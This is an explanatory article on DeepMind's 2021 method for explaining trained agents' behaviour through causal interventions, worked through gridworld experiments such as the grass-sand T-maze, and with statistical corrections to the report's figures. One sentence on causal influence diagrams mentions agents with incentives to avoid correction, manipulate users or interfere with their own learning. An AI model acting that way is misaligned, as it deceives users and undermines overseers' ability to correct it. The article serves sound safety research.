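# Causal experiments to explain agent behaviour: DeepMind's 2021 methodology

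## Why watching an agent does not explain it

Causal analysis of agent behaviour is a method for finding out why a trained AI system acts as it does. An analyst, who studies the system but did not train it, changes one thing about its situation and measures whether its behaviour changes. Grégoire Déletang and eight DeepMind colleagues described the method in a March 2021 technical report, *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, and tried it on six questions an analyst might ask.

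The DeepMind researchers studied agents, which are programs that receive observations and choose actions. Their agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee's *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* describes reinforcement learning as a collection of methods for learning a policy that optimises some measure, such as reward. A policy is the rule that determines what the agent does next, given what it has observed. The environment supplies the observations and responds to the actions. In this kind of research it is often a gridworld, a small board of squares with walls and objects on it. A rollout is one recorded run of an agent in an environment. Developers choose the reward and build the training environments, but nobody writes the policy. Training produces it as a large set of numerical weights, and the developers then have to work out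 what rule those weights implement.

Suppose an agent is trained in a corridor with an apple at one end and a lamp always beside the apple. Reaching the apple earns the reward, and a coin toss decides which end it is at. After training, the agent walks to the apple in all of a thousand rollouts. It may be following the apple, or it may be following the lamp and ignoring the apple. Both rules produce the same steps and earn the same reward, so another thousand rollouts would not distinguish them. To find out which rule the agent uses, the analyst has to put the lamp at the opposite end from the apple and see which way the agent goes.

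An agent that uses lamps to find apples will have a perfect record until it meets a lamp with no apple, so its score can't reveal the problem before then. The Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* makes the general point that reward, episode time and success rates give an incomplete picture of what deep RL agents know or will do next.

### Who proposed the method, and why

Déletang and colleagues belonged to DeepMind's AGI Safety Analysis team (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's). They wrote that they worried about machine learning systems becoming less predictable and more opaque as they become more powerful, because safe deployment depends on explanations that people can understand. They were also motivated by their own mistakes, writing that they had often misread agents because they lacked a rigorous method.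 This is easy to do, because anyone who watches a small figure cross a board towards an apple forms an explanation within seconds, and it usually fits what they saw.

The DeepMind researchers compared the tests they wanted to the trials that a medical treatment has to pass. The comparison works well for two reasons. First, a trial can establish that a drug works before anyone knows what it does inside a cell, and an analyst is in roughly the same position with a network whose weights can't be understood by looking at them. Second, researchers in a trial assign the drug instead of relying on the records of patients who happened to take it, which breaks the link between taking the drug and everything else about the patient.

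DeepMind's safety researchers published a companion post, "What mechanisms drive agent behaviour?". Analytics India Magazine covered the report soon after publication and presented its methods as a way to predict failures in AI systems. This practical benefit is indirect. Once an analyst has established that the agent follows lamps, they can predict where it will go wrong.

### Three kinds of question

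Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose notation Déletang's team used, sorts questions about cause and effect into three kinds. Questions of association are about what one thing indicates about another, such as how often patients who took a drug recover. Questions of intervention are about what happens if someone acts, such as how often patients would recover if we gave them the drug. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2020) give the example of whether a patient who survived after taking a drug two weeks earlier would have recovered without it.

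The first two kinds of question can have opposite answers. In the invented figures below, doctors treated 1,000 patients, half mildly ill and half severely ill, and gave the drug mostly to the severely ill.

| | Took the drug | Recovered | Did not take it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| Severe cases | 400 | 200 | 100 | 30 |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

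Patients who took the drug recovered less often than those who did not, 58% against 70%. Yet within each row, those who took it recovered more often, 90% against 80% for mild cases and 50% against 30% for severe ones. Severity is a confounder, a factor that influences two variables and so makes them correlate even if neither causes the other. Here it influences both who gets the drug and who recovers, strongly enough to make a useful drug look harmful.

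Pearl's notation keeps the two questions apart. Let X be treatment, Y recovery and Z severity. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of recovery among patients whose treatment happened to be x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of recovery when someone sets treatment to x from outside, whatever would normally have determined it. If severity is the only confounder, then:

P(Y | X = x) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z | X = x)

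P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

Both formulas sum over the values of Z and differ only in the last factor. Of the patients who took the drug, 80% were severe cases, so the first formula gives 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%. Only half of all patients were severe cases, so the second gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. If no one received the drug, the second formula would give 55%. Giving everyone the drug would therefore raise recovery by 15 percentage points, although the raw records suggested it would lower recovery by 12.

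Behind the second formula stands a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its causes and of chance. For the drug there are three:

Z = f(U₁), X = g(Z, U₂), Y = h(X, Z, U₃)

The U terms represent everything the model treats as random. An intervention replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Severity then still affects recovery, but it no longer affects who takes the drug.

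Counterfactual questions require more than this. Suppose a severely ill patient took the drug and recovered, and we want to know whether she would have recovered without it. Of every 100 such patients, 50 recover with the drug and 30 without it. If the drug never harms anyone, the 30 are all among the 50, so the chance that she would have recovered anyway is 30 in 50, or 60%. If the drug cures some patients and harms others, the two groups may not overlap, and the chance could be as low as zero. Even a flawless trial would produce the same 50% and 30% in both cases. Answering the question requires the equations themselves, with the chance terms held to values that fit what happened in her case. A doctor cannot rerun a patient's illness, but an analyst can often rerun a simulated agent by resetting the agent and the environment to the same starting state, keeping the same random numbers and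 changing one thing.

In the corridor, the coin toss is the confounder because it determines the positions of both the apple and the lamp. P(goes left | lamp on the left) is therefore 1 whether the agent steers by the lamp or by the apple. If the analyst instead sets the lamp's position by hand and leaves the apple's to the coin, P(goes left | do(lamp on the left)) is still 1 for an agent that steers by the lamp. For an agent that steers by the apple, it drops to one half, because the apple is on the left only half the time.

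The hospital records were enough to recover the effect of the drug without a trial, because doctors had treated some patients of each kind and left others untreated, and the records showed how ill each patient was. In the corridor example, however, no rollout has the lamp at one end and the apple at the other, so the table has no row to look up for that case. Observation can therefore answer some causal questions, given luck and good records, but Déletang and colleagues claimed that it could not answer any of their six.

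### What counts as an explanation

DeepMind's 2021 report argues that an explanation of behaviour should be causal. It should identify what makes the agent act as it does, not just a pattern that accompanies the action. It should also use high-level terms, as in the report's example "the agent prefers green over red apples", and the analyst should confirm it by experiment. The method should work under black-box conditions, using only the agent's inputs and outputs.

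Understood causally, the statement that an agent "prefers" the green apple is a claim about what happens under a set of manipulations. If the analyst swaps the colours of the two apples, the agent should go the other way. If the analyst swaps their positions, it should follow the green one. If the analyst makes the green apple smaller or moves it somewhat further off, the agent should still choose it, within a range that the analyst has to state. If the agent goes left whatever the colours, the claim is false. "Prefers" is a word from human psychology, and a sceptic might suspect that it brings back the storytelling that the methodology was meant to remove. But if the predicted results come in, the word is a fair abbreviation for them and need not imply desire or experience.

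High-level descriptions are also more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a network. That person can act on "it prefers green apples", but a complete list of the network's weights would explain nothing to them. The same high-level description may fit two networks with quite different weights.

The drawback of experiments is that they explain an agent's behaviour only under the manipulations that were tested. An agent may follow green apples in every test but respond to something else in a room that nobody thought to build. The analyst also has to think of a rival explanation before testing it. Moving the lamp is easy, but an analyst who took it for decoration would have no reason to try. Medicine has the same problem with side effects that no trial was designed to measure.

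### Other ways to understand an agent

Most researchers who wanted to understand neural networks were looking inside them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of that field, explains that behavioural methods instead treat the model as a black box and study how outputs depend on inputs. They therefore apply to any architecture and to proprietary systems, but they give little insight into the internal process that leads to a decision. Déletang's team accepted that limitation in exchange for generality. But access to a model's internals does not guarantee a better understanding of its behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools for reading a language model's activations. Those agents predicted the effects of edits to the model's prompts no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

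*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) is closer in spirit to the DeepMind report. It describes ToMnet, a network trained to learn about agents purely by watching them. One part of ToMnet condenses an agent's past episodes into a short numerical summary of its character, another does the same for the episode in progress, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next. ToMnet received the full gridworld and the agent's moves as input, but not the agent's parameters, reward or policy. In the simplest experiment, which used 1,000 agents with random preferences for some directions over others, its predictions came close to those of an ideal statistical reasoner after a handful of observed moves. With more capable agents, ToMnet passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether a child understands that others can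 hold false beliefs.

Rabinowitz and colleagues argued that people understand one another with almost no reference to the machinery inside, and that the measure of such understanding is how much it helps with prediction and planning. Déletang's team agrees with the first claim. The corridor example shows a problem with the second, because an observer could predict every move the agent makes there without knowing whether it follows the apple or the lamp. An observer can therefore predict well in familiar settings and still be wrong about the cause.

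ToMnet did learn its agents' goals just by watching them, but Rabinowitz's team had placed the walls, objects and agents in the gridworlds at random. The researchers had therefore already done much of the randomising that an experiment requires, which breaks up coincidences like the one that ties lamps to apples.

A different line of research starts before there is any agent to watch. From about 2019, Tom Everitt and others at DeepMind developed causal influence diagrams, graphs that show how an agent's decision, the facts it depends on and the reward it earns affect one another. Google DeepMind (2022) described the diagrams as relating a training setup to the incentives it creates, so that developers can spot risks before they train anything. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, was concerned with agents that have an incentive to avoid correction, manipulate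 users or interfere with their own learning. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) supplied exact graphical tests. One detects a response incentive, which marks the changes in the environment that affect an optimal decision. Another detects an instrumental control incentive, which exists where an agent can influence its reward through some variable.

Pedro Ortega and Shane Legg co-wrote both that paper and the report on causal analysis, and the two projects are better seen as complementary. An incentive diagram shows what an optimal agent would have reason to do. In a diagram of the corridor with both objects in plain view, the apple carries a response incentive and the lamp carries none, because an agent that can see the apple gains nothing from the lamp. The trained agent may still steer by the lamp, since doing so loses it no reward in training. The diagram doesn't show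 this because it describes the setup, not what this particular network learned.

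## Running an analysis from first probe to causal query

To find out what a particular network learned, an analyst has to run it and interfere with it. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* gives an order for the work:

1. Put the trained agent in one or more test environments and change things to see what it responds to.
2. Settle on a question and on the few variables needed to state it.
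3. Write a causal model of how those variables affect one another.
4. Estimate the model's probabilities from rollouts.
5. Query the model.
6. Make the same change in the simulator and check that the agent does what the model predicts.

Déletang and colleagues called the approach labour-intensive. A person decides what to try and what to measure.

### Rewinding and branching a run

The simulator is the program that runs the agent and the environment together. At each time step t the environment is in some state wₜ and produces an observation oₜ. The agent updates its memory mₜ and chooses an action aₜ. Chance can enter at any of these points. A maze may place its objects at random, for example, and the agents in these experiments compute a probability for each of four moves and then draw one. Déletang's team collected all of this chance into a single quantity, the random seed ω, and wrote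 everything else as fixed functions:

wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω), oₜ = O(wₜ, ω)

mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω), aₜ = A(mₜ, ω)

This is natural for software, because a computer calculates its "random" numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Once the analyst fixes ω, the four equations are deterministic, so a second run from the same start repeats every step of the original.

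The analyst can therefore rewind a run to any step and branch it. Suppose an agent walks past a pool of lava on its way to a reward. The analyst goes back to the second step, puts a lava tile next to the agent, and lets the run continue. Both runs have the same first step and the same seed, so the lava tile must account for any difference between them. Changing the seed at the first step instead gives a fresh run.

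Google DeepMind later released the Agent Debugger, code for this kind of analysis that works on gridworlds built with the company's Pycoworld software. The debugger stores each moment of a run as a node, which holds the full state of the environment and the agent's memory and seed. An intervention takes a node and returns an altered copy, so the original stays available for other branches. The analyst can also set a breakpoint, a condition such as "three steps have passed". The debugger runs the agent until the condition holds, applies the intervention and then resumes the run. The released version allows one breakpoint per run.

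At a breakpoint, the analyst can move, add or remove an object, replace a floor tile, change a seed, or force the agent's next few actions. When the analyst forces an action, the network still processes its observations and updates its memory, and the debugger overrides only the move. The agent's seed at each step depends on its seed at the previous step, not on what happened on the board. Two branches therefore use the same random number at the same step, so if the agent turns left in one and right in the other, the difference is not due to chance.

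This analysis requires more access than "black-box" might suggest. The analyst never has to interpret the agent's memory, but does have to save and restore it. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs may be unable to do that.

### From rollouts to a causal model

A complete record of a run is too detailed to reason about, so the causal model contains only a few variables. Some are features of the run, such as "the agent takes the left path". Others are hypotheses, such as "the agent avoids lava", and the analyst gives these a prior probability. To set every variable freely, the analyst also needs the variables to be logically independent. For example, "the reward is on the left" and "the reward is on the right" would not work as separate variables, because the analyst cannot make both true at once.

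The analyst then estimates the unknown probabilities by counting how often each event occurs in rollouts. If the question is which of two types an agent belongs to, the analyst may also need to run stock agents, whose training is known, to learn how each type behaves.

Déletang and colleagues did not use the raw frequencies. They started each estimate from a flat Dirichlet prior, which treats every possible set of probabilities for the outcomes as equally likely before any data come in. With K possible outcomes and N runs, of which nᵢ ended in outcome i, the estimate is

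(nᵢ + 1) / (N + K)

This amounts to adding one imaginary run of each outcome to the real ones. If an agent that can go left or right goes left in 9 of 10 runs, the estimated probability of left is 10/12, or 0.83, instead of 0.9. The imaginary runs make little difference after several hundred real ones. With no real runs, the estimate is one half.

The last component is a causal reasoning engine, a program that uses the finished model to answer questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. The 2021 report does not name the engine, but *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (Genewein, McGrath and colleagues, 2020), which appeared a few months earlier and shares seven of the report's nine authors, provides suitable algorithms. It represents a process as a tree of everything that could happen, with a probability on each branch. To condition on an event, the algorithm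 removes every path on which the event does not occur and rescales the remaining probabilities, which can change the probabilities of earlier events. To intervene, it changes the tree only where the event is decided and leaves everything earlier alone. In the hospital example, learning that a patient took the drug raises the probability that she was severely ill from 50% to 80%, while giving her the drug leaves it at 50%.

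### The grass-sand experiment

The simplest use of the whole procedure in the 2021 report tests whether an agent goes where the reward is or follows something else. The environment is a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a junction with one arm to each side. A reward pill lies at the end of one arm. The floor is either grass or sand, and in the basic version the pill is always in the same arm for a given floor type, so an agent could find it from the floor alone.

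Déletang's team trained agent A only on mazes with this pairing. They trained agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill position, so the floor gave it no useful information. In the released version of the maze, both agents see the whole board, including the pill, from the first step, so agent A could have learned to use the pill, but it never needed to during training.

The causal model has four variables. R is the pill's position, F is the floor type, T is the arm the agent ends up in, and C is an unobserved factor that ties R to F. The arrows are:

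C → R, C → F, R → T, F → T

It is still unclear how strong each of the two arrows into T is for each agent. For every rollout, the researchers picked one of the two ordinary mazes at random, randomly decided whether to switch the pill to the other arm, and recorded where the agent finished. They also intervened on the floor at random. The table gives the resulting probabilities, estimated from 1,000 rollouts.

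| Situation | Agent's choice | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left, no intervention | Left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Pill on the right, no intervention | Right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Analyst puts the pill on the left | Left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Analyst puts the pill on the right | Right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Analyst makes the floor grass | Left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Analyst makes the floor sand | Right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

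Both agents find the pill almost every time until the analyst moves something. After that, B still does, but A finds it only about half the time.

A almost always goes left on grass and right on sand. When the floor is unrelated to the pill's location, this rule takes A to the pill in about half the runs, so the 0.536 does not mean that A is guessing.

When the analyst moves the pill from the right arm to the left, the probability that A goes left rises by less than one percentage point, from 0.527 (1 − 0.473) to 0.536. Changing the floor from sand to grass raises it by 98 points, from 0.013 to 0.996. For B, moving the pill changes the probability by 99 points, and changing the floor changes it by about one.

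The report mistakenly describes agent A as trained on mazes with sand and the pill on the left, or grass and the pill on the right. An agent that had learned this pairing would go right on grass, but in the table A goes left on grass with probability 0.996. Google DeepMind's code matches the table. It puts the pill at the north end of the maze when the floor is sand, and that end is labelled "right" in the accompanying notebook. The agent enters from the west, so the north arm is on its left, which may be how the mix-up arose. Swapping the names of the two floors doesn't change the conclusion that A's choice depends on the floor and B's does not.

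### Why watching could not supply the numbers

To calculate the effect of moving the pill, Déletang and colleagues used the adjustment formula, which has the same form as the calculation for the drug, with the floor in place of the severity of the illness:

P(T = l | do(R = l)) = Σ P(T = l | F = f, R = l) · P(F = f)

The sum runs over the two floor types. In the graph, the direct arrow from R to T represents the effect the analyst wants to measure. A second path runs back from R to C and then forward through F to T, and it makes the agent's choice correlate with the pill's position even if the agent ignores the pill. Comparing runs on the same floor blocks this second path, and weighting the results for each floor by P(F = f) gives the effect of the intervention.

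Written out for the maze, the formula is:

P(T = l | F = grass, R = l) · ½ + P(T = l | F = sand, R = l) · ½

An analyst who only watches the agent can estimate the first probability very well. If 1,000 ordinary rollouts include 500 with grass and the pill on the left, and the agent goes left in all 500, the estimate is 501/502, or 0.998. But the second probability concerns sand with the pill on the left, a combination that never occurs in ordinary mazes.

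The software would still return an answer. With no runs to count, the flat prior sets the missing probability to 0.5, and the formula gives ½ × 0.998 + ½ × 0.5, or about 0.75. It gives this result for both agents, although the measured figures are 0.536 for A and 0.996 for B. The number comes from the prior and contains no information about what either agent would do. Genewein and colleagues had a related problem in their algorithms when an event had probability zero. They used a uniform distribution in that case and described the choice as arbitrary.

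When an intervention creates a situation that would never arise by itself, the report's procedure requires the analyst to run new rollouts from that situation and separately estimate what follows. In the T-maze, switching the pill at random provides these rollouts, with about 250 for each of the four combinations of floor and pill.

Once the analyst places the pill at random, its position no longer depends on the floor, so the proportion of runs in which A goes left when the pill is on the left already estimates the effect of putting it there. The adjustment formula then corrects only for chance imbalance in how many grass and sand runs had the pill on each side. Randomizing the pill's position also works for an analyst who has never noticed the floor, whereas adjusting for a variable requires measuring it. That analyst would learn that A does not follow the pill, but not what it follows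 instead.

Google DeepMind's notebook takes this direct route. It creates 100 starting points with different seeds, puts the pill at the chosen end in every one, and counts where the agent finishes, with no prior and no adjustment formula. This is in effect the check at the end of the workflow. The tile that ends the episode lies underneath the pill, so the analyst has to move the tile along with the pill. The notebook also counts every final position outside the north arm as "left", so an agent stuck in the entrance corridor would count as having gone left.

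### How certain the figures are

The value 0.996 appears six times in the table and again in the results of other experiments. Measured success rates would be unlikely to match so often, so the prior probably explains the repetition. An agent that succeeds in all 250 of 250 runs gets an estimate of 251/252, which is 0.996 to three decimal places. Any perfect record over 221 to 283 runs rounds to the same figure, and when 1,000 runs are divided at random among four combinations, the number in each should nearly always fall in that range. So 0.996 most likely means that the agent never failed. Agent A's 0.987 is consistent with this explanation, since two wrong turns in 230 runs would give 229/232.

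Déletang and colleagues reported these probabilities without confidence intervals. For 250 successes in 250 runs, an exact 95% interval runs from 98.5% to 100%, where the lower end is the success rate p at which p²⁵⁰ = 0.025. For 228 successes in 230 runs, the interval is roughly 97% to 99.9%. The two intervals overlap, and the gap between 0.987 and 0.996 is no reason to think A is worse than B at the ordinary task. If agent A's 0.536 came from 500 runs, its interval would be about 0.49 to 0.58, which includes 0.5. These margins are all much smaller than the gap between 0.536 and 0.996, so the main finding does not depend on the missing intervals.

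More rollouts would narrow the intervals without making the evidence much broader. In the released version of the maze, the agent always starts on the same square and the walls never change. Only the floor and the pill's position vary at the start, so 1,000 rollouts cover four boards. The 250 runs on each board differ only in the random numbers the agent uses to pick its moves. The runs show precisely what A does on those four boards, but not what it would do in a longer corridor or on a floor that is half grass and half sand.

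Each interval also describes only one trained network. The experiment had a single agent A and a single agent B, and because training involves chance, two networks trained the same way can behave differently. Earlier work on a similar problem had found that agents trained in a maze seemed to follow the colour of the goal object rather than its shape when the two conflicted. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and evaluated them on over 10 million episodes. The results for agent A are enough for an analyst deciding whether to deploy it, but a developer who wants to know how often training on correlated mazes produces an agent that follows the floor would have to train and test many agents.

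## Choosing the intervention that fits the question

In the grass-sand maze, the analyst has to move the pill because its position always matches the floor. The other five experiments in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* pose different problems, so the analyst has to change something different in each.

### Where an agent stores what it has seen

The floor-memory environment is a short, wide corridor that ends in a junction. A single square of grass or sand behind the starting position indicates which arm holds the pill. In Google DeepMind's code, the agent sees only the 3×3 block of squares around it, so the cue is out of sight after a step or two and the agent must keep the information somewhere.

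Agent A has an internal memory, a layer of the network whose contents carry over from one step to the next. Agent B has none and chooses every move from its current view alone. B can still solve the maze by walking along the left wall after grass and the right wall after sand, then taking the arm on the same side at the junction. Its position along the way preserves the information about whether it saw grass or sand. A also walks along the walls, so recordings of the two agents look much the same.

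To tell agents A and B apart, the analyst lets each agent take three steps and then forces it to make two sideways moves, which carry it to the opposite wall. A still ends up on the correct side with probability 0.996. For B, that probability falls to 0.107 when the forced moves are in one direction and 0.004 when they are in the other.

An agent may fail after a push simply because it has landed in an unfamiliar situation. We can rule this out for B because it has no memory of being pushed and sees exactly what it would see at the right-hand wall on an ordinary sand run, so it has to act as it would on sand. A black-box analyst could not use this argument, because they would not know how B was built.

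Suppose B did have an internal memory and still failed. Its memory might then hold "grass" while its view showed the right-hand wall, a combination that would rarely occur in training. B might have failed because it steers by position, or because the forced moves disrupted its memory. A useful control would force the agent one move sideways and one move back, so that it is disturbed in a similar way but ends where it started. If it succeeds after that but fails after the full push, its position is the more likely reason.

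The analyst should also look at how the agent fails, because the released notebook records only which side of the corridor the agent finishes on. An agent that stopped after the push would get the same score as one that walked into the wrong arm, but only the second would be following the wall.

A's success is easier to interpret because its position was misleading and the cue was out of sight, so the information almost certainly came from its internal memory. The only other possibility is that it walked back to look at the cue again, since the 12 steps it has after the push in the notebook are enough to do that and still reach the correct arm. A recording of the route would show whether it did.

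Agents may come to use this kind of external memory without anyone intending it. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) found that reinforcement learning agents can use a visible path as a record of where they have been. It compares how much capacity an agent needs to reach the same performance with and without the path visible. This measures how much remembering the environment can do for an agent, whereas the push tests whether one particular trained agent depends on its position.

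### Where an agent's success rate comes from

The pick-up environment is a room with one pill. Agent A trained with the pill anywhere in the room, and agent B trained with it only in the southern quadrant. On the restricted task, B collects the pill with probability 0.965, so this result does not reveal a problem.

The analyst then moves the pill to each quadrant in turn. A's success rate hardly changes. B's is 0.986 in the south, 0.230 in the north, and 0.507 and 0.711 in the other two quadrants. The mean of these four rates is about 0.61, which an agent that was mediocre in every quadrant could also have. The mean also depends on weighting the quadrants equally. If 90% of pills were in the south and 10% in the north, B would succeed about 91% of the time overall but still fail on 77% of the pills in the north.

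Google DeepMind's code suggests why B does so badly when the pill is in the north. In B's training environment, the agent always starts in one corner of the room, with the pill in the diagonally opposite quadrant. B starts in the quadrant that the notebook calls "north", so it does worst when the pill is closest. B may have learned to head diagonally across the room, which would take it away from a pill a square or two behind it. To test this explanation, the analyst would have to move B's starting position as well as the pill, but the notebook moves only the pill.

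Unlike the floor in the T-maze, nothing in this room influences both the pill's position and the agent's success. The probability of success when the analyst puts the pill in the north is therefore the same as when it happens to be there:

P(R = 1 | do(G = north)) = P(R = 1 | G = north)

Here R = 1 means that the agent gets the pill, and G is the pill's quadrant. There is no confounder to remove, so an analyst with recordings from a room where pills appeared everywhere could sort the recordings by quadrant instead of intervening. The intervention is useful because B's usual environment never puts a pill in the north, and it supplies those missing cases.

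### What an agent would have done

The gated room experiment tests a counterfactual. Two side rooms each contain a red apple and a green apple, and a gate blocks one of the rooms. One type of agent nearly always takes red and the other nearly always takes green. The analyst sees an agent of unknown type go into the left room and take the red apple, and asks what it would have taken if the right room had been open instead.

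The analyst starts by working out which type the agent probably is. If the two types are equally common, and each takes its usual colour with probability 0.996, then:

P(red type | took red) = (0.5 × 0.996) / (0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.004) = 0.996

The analyst then opens the other room in the model and adds up the two ways the agent could take red again:

0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.992

Déletang and colleagues reported this figure. The first product covers a red-type agent acting as usual. The second covers a green-type agent that took red by mistake and would do so again.

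The calculation draws new random numbers for the imagined run, although a strict counterfactual would reuse those from the actual run. The true answer could be anywhere from 0.992 to 1, depending on how an agent's mistakes in the two rooms are related. This range is narrow because the agents are so consistent, and it would be much wider for an agent that took red 60% of the time.

The analyst uses the stock agents to learn how each type behaves when the right room is open, without manipulating the agent in question. The notebook moves the gate manually for the stock agents, but the environment already opens each room in about half of all runs, so an analyst could get the same information just by watching them.

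This is a counterexample to the report's claim that none of its six questions can be answered by observation alone. Training the stock agents to seek different apples was a kind of intervention, but it changed how other agents were made, and the report's claim was about manipulating the situation under study. The pick-up room is a milder exception, because varied enough recordings would have been sufficient there too.

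Observation narrows down the possibilities but doesn't always settle the answer. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived bounds on what an agent will do in environments where nobody has observed it, assuming that a world model guides its behaviour. The bounds are a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioural data alone, so an analyst who needs a more precise answer must add something, such as an experiment or a further assumption.

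The gated room relies on the strong assumption that every agent is one of two types. An agent that took red on the left and green on the right would fit neither, and after one observation in the left room the model would confidently make the wrong prediction about the right room. Colour is also tied to distance, because the green apple in the released layout is always one square closer to the entrance than the red one. An agent that seems to prefer one colour may instead have learned to take the nearer or the farther apple. In that case, the prediction about the other room would be right, but the explanation would be wrong. The analyst could check this by swapping the apples.

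### Which of two agents is the leader

In the mimic environment, a red agent and a blue agent each move one step left or right. The leader picks a direction at random, and the other agent copies it most of the time. The analyst wants to know which agent is the leader.

Watching red and blue doesn't show which one is the leader. Let m be the probability that the imitator makes the same move as the leader. If red leads, the probability that both go left is ½ × m, and it is the same if blue leads. Every other combination of moves is also equally likely whichever one leads, so the probability that blue is the leader stays at 0.5 however long the analyst watches.

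Pushing the red agent to the left breaks the symmetry. If blue is the leader it ignores the push and goes left half the time, but if it is the imitator it goes left with probability m. By Bayes' rule:

P(blue leads | do(red left), blue left) = 0.5 / (0.5 + m)

P(blue leads | do(red left), blue right) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 1 − m)

Déletang and colleagues reported posteriors of 0.361 for the first and 0.823 for the second. Solving for m gives 0.885 and 0.892, so the imitator matched the leader about 89% of the time. But the experiment is described as having an imitator that acts at random 10% of the time. A random move still agrees with the leader half the time, so m should be 0.95 and the posteriors 0.345 and 0.909. The released notebook uses the 0.95 rule. The published numbers are closer to those for an imitator that does the opposite of the leader 10% of the time, which would give 0.357 and 0.833.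 The direction of the inference is the same in each case.

One push is fairly weak evidence, but the analyst can repeat it. Each push where blue goes the other way multiplies the odds that blue leads by 0.823/0.177, or about 4.6, and each push where blue goes the same way multiplies them by 0.361/0.639, or about 0.56. If blue is the leader, it should match about five of ten pushes, and the probability that it is the leader would rise to 0.992. If blue is the imitator, it should match about nine, and that probability would fall to about 0.03. This assumes that the agents keep the same roles across pushes.

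The calculation also assumes that one of the two agents is the leader. If both were following a light that the analyst had not noticed, blue would ignore pushes to red, just as a leader would, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that blue was the leader. Pushing blue as well would reveal the mistake, because red would ignore those pushes too.

Observation fails here partly because the leader chooses its direction by coin toss. If the analyst knew that the leader went left 90% of the time, the occasional disagreements would be informative, because the agent that went left would be nine times as likely as the other to be the leader. The notebook's version uses a few lines of hand-written rules instead of trained networks, so it tests the reasoning but provides no evidence about what learned agents do.

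### Whether a closed door matters because of the key

The key-door environment has a small room with a key and a doorway leading to the pill. The door is sometimes open and sometimes closed, and an agent needs the key to open a closed door. Agent A trained with both open and closed doors, and agent B only with closed ones. The analyst wants to know whether the state of the door affects an agent's success by changing whether it picks up the key. That influence would be a path-specific effect, the part of one variable's effect on another that passes along one chain of causes.

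Plain success rates are misleading here. A gets the pill with probability 0.974 when it has picked up the key and 0.989 when it has not, which makes the key look slightly harmful. The door is a confounder, because A usually leaves the key behind only when the door is open and it doesn't need one. Déletang and colleagues therefore intervened on the key and on the door separately:

| Intervention | Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
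|---|---|---|---|
| Give the agent the key | Gets the pill | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Withhold the key | Gets the pill | 0.497 | 0.334 |
| Close the door | Picks up the key | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Open the door | Picks up the key | 0.513 | 0.996 |

A picks up the key in 51.3% of runs with an open door, although the report describes it as appearing to do so only if the door is closed. Some of these pick-ups could be accidents, since an agent collects the key by walking over it. The room in the released code has only nine squares, with the agent and the key placed at random. Even if A always took a shortest route, and chose one that crossed the key whenever possible, it would pick up the key in only 37.5% of these runs, so A sometimes goes out of its way for a key it doesn't need.

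To measure the path from door to key to pill, the report multiplies the effects along it. With D for the door, K for the key and R for the reward:

f(D = d) = Σ P(R = 1 | do(K = k)) · P(K = k | do(D = d))

The sum runs over having and not having the key. For agent A:

f(closed) = 0.979 × 0.998 + 0.497 × 0.002 = 0.978

f(open) = 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 = 0.744

The difference is 0.234 for A. The same calculation gives about 0.001 for B, because B picks up the key whatever the state of the door. Déletang and colleagues concluded that only A uses this path.

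That conclusion holds up, but the size of A's effect is hard to interpret because the first factor in the formula, the chance of getting the pill with or without the key, is an average over open and closed doors. A's chance without the key is 0.497, almost exactly what we would expect if half the doors are open, A nearly always succeeds at those, and it never gets through a closed one. So lacking the key barely reduces A's chance of getting the pill when the door is open, but removes nearly all of it when the door is closed.

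We can separate the two cases by holding the door's actual state fixed and changing only how often A picks up the key. The figures below are approximate, and we assume that A never gets through a closed door without the key.

| Actual door | A picks up the key as often as when the door is closed | A picks up the key as often as when the door is open | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0 |
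| Closed | 0.960 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Average of the two | 0.978 | 0.744 | 0.234 |

The reported 0.234 is the average of an effect of zero when the door is open and 0.47 when it is closed, so it doesn't describe either case. A developer worried that A might mistake a closed door for an open one needs the second row, where success would fall from 96% to about 49%. If A mistook an open door for a closed one, it would waste a few steps fetching the key but still get the pill. Multiplying the effects along a path gives a single meaningful number only if the key is equally useful whether the door is open or closed, but here it helps only when the door is closed.

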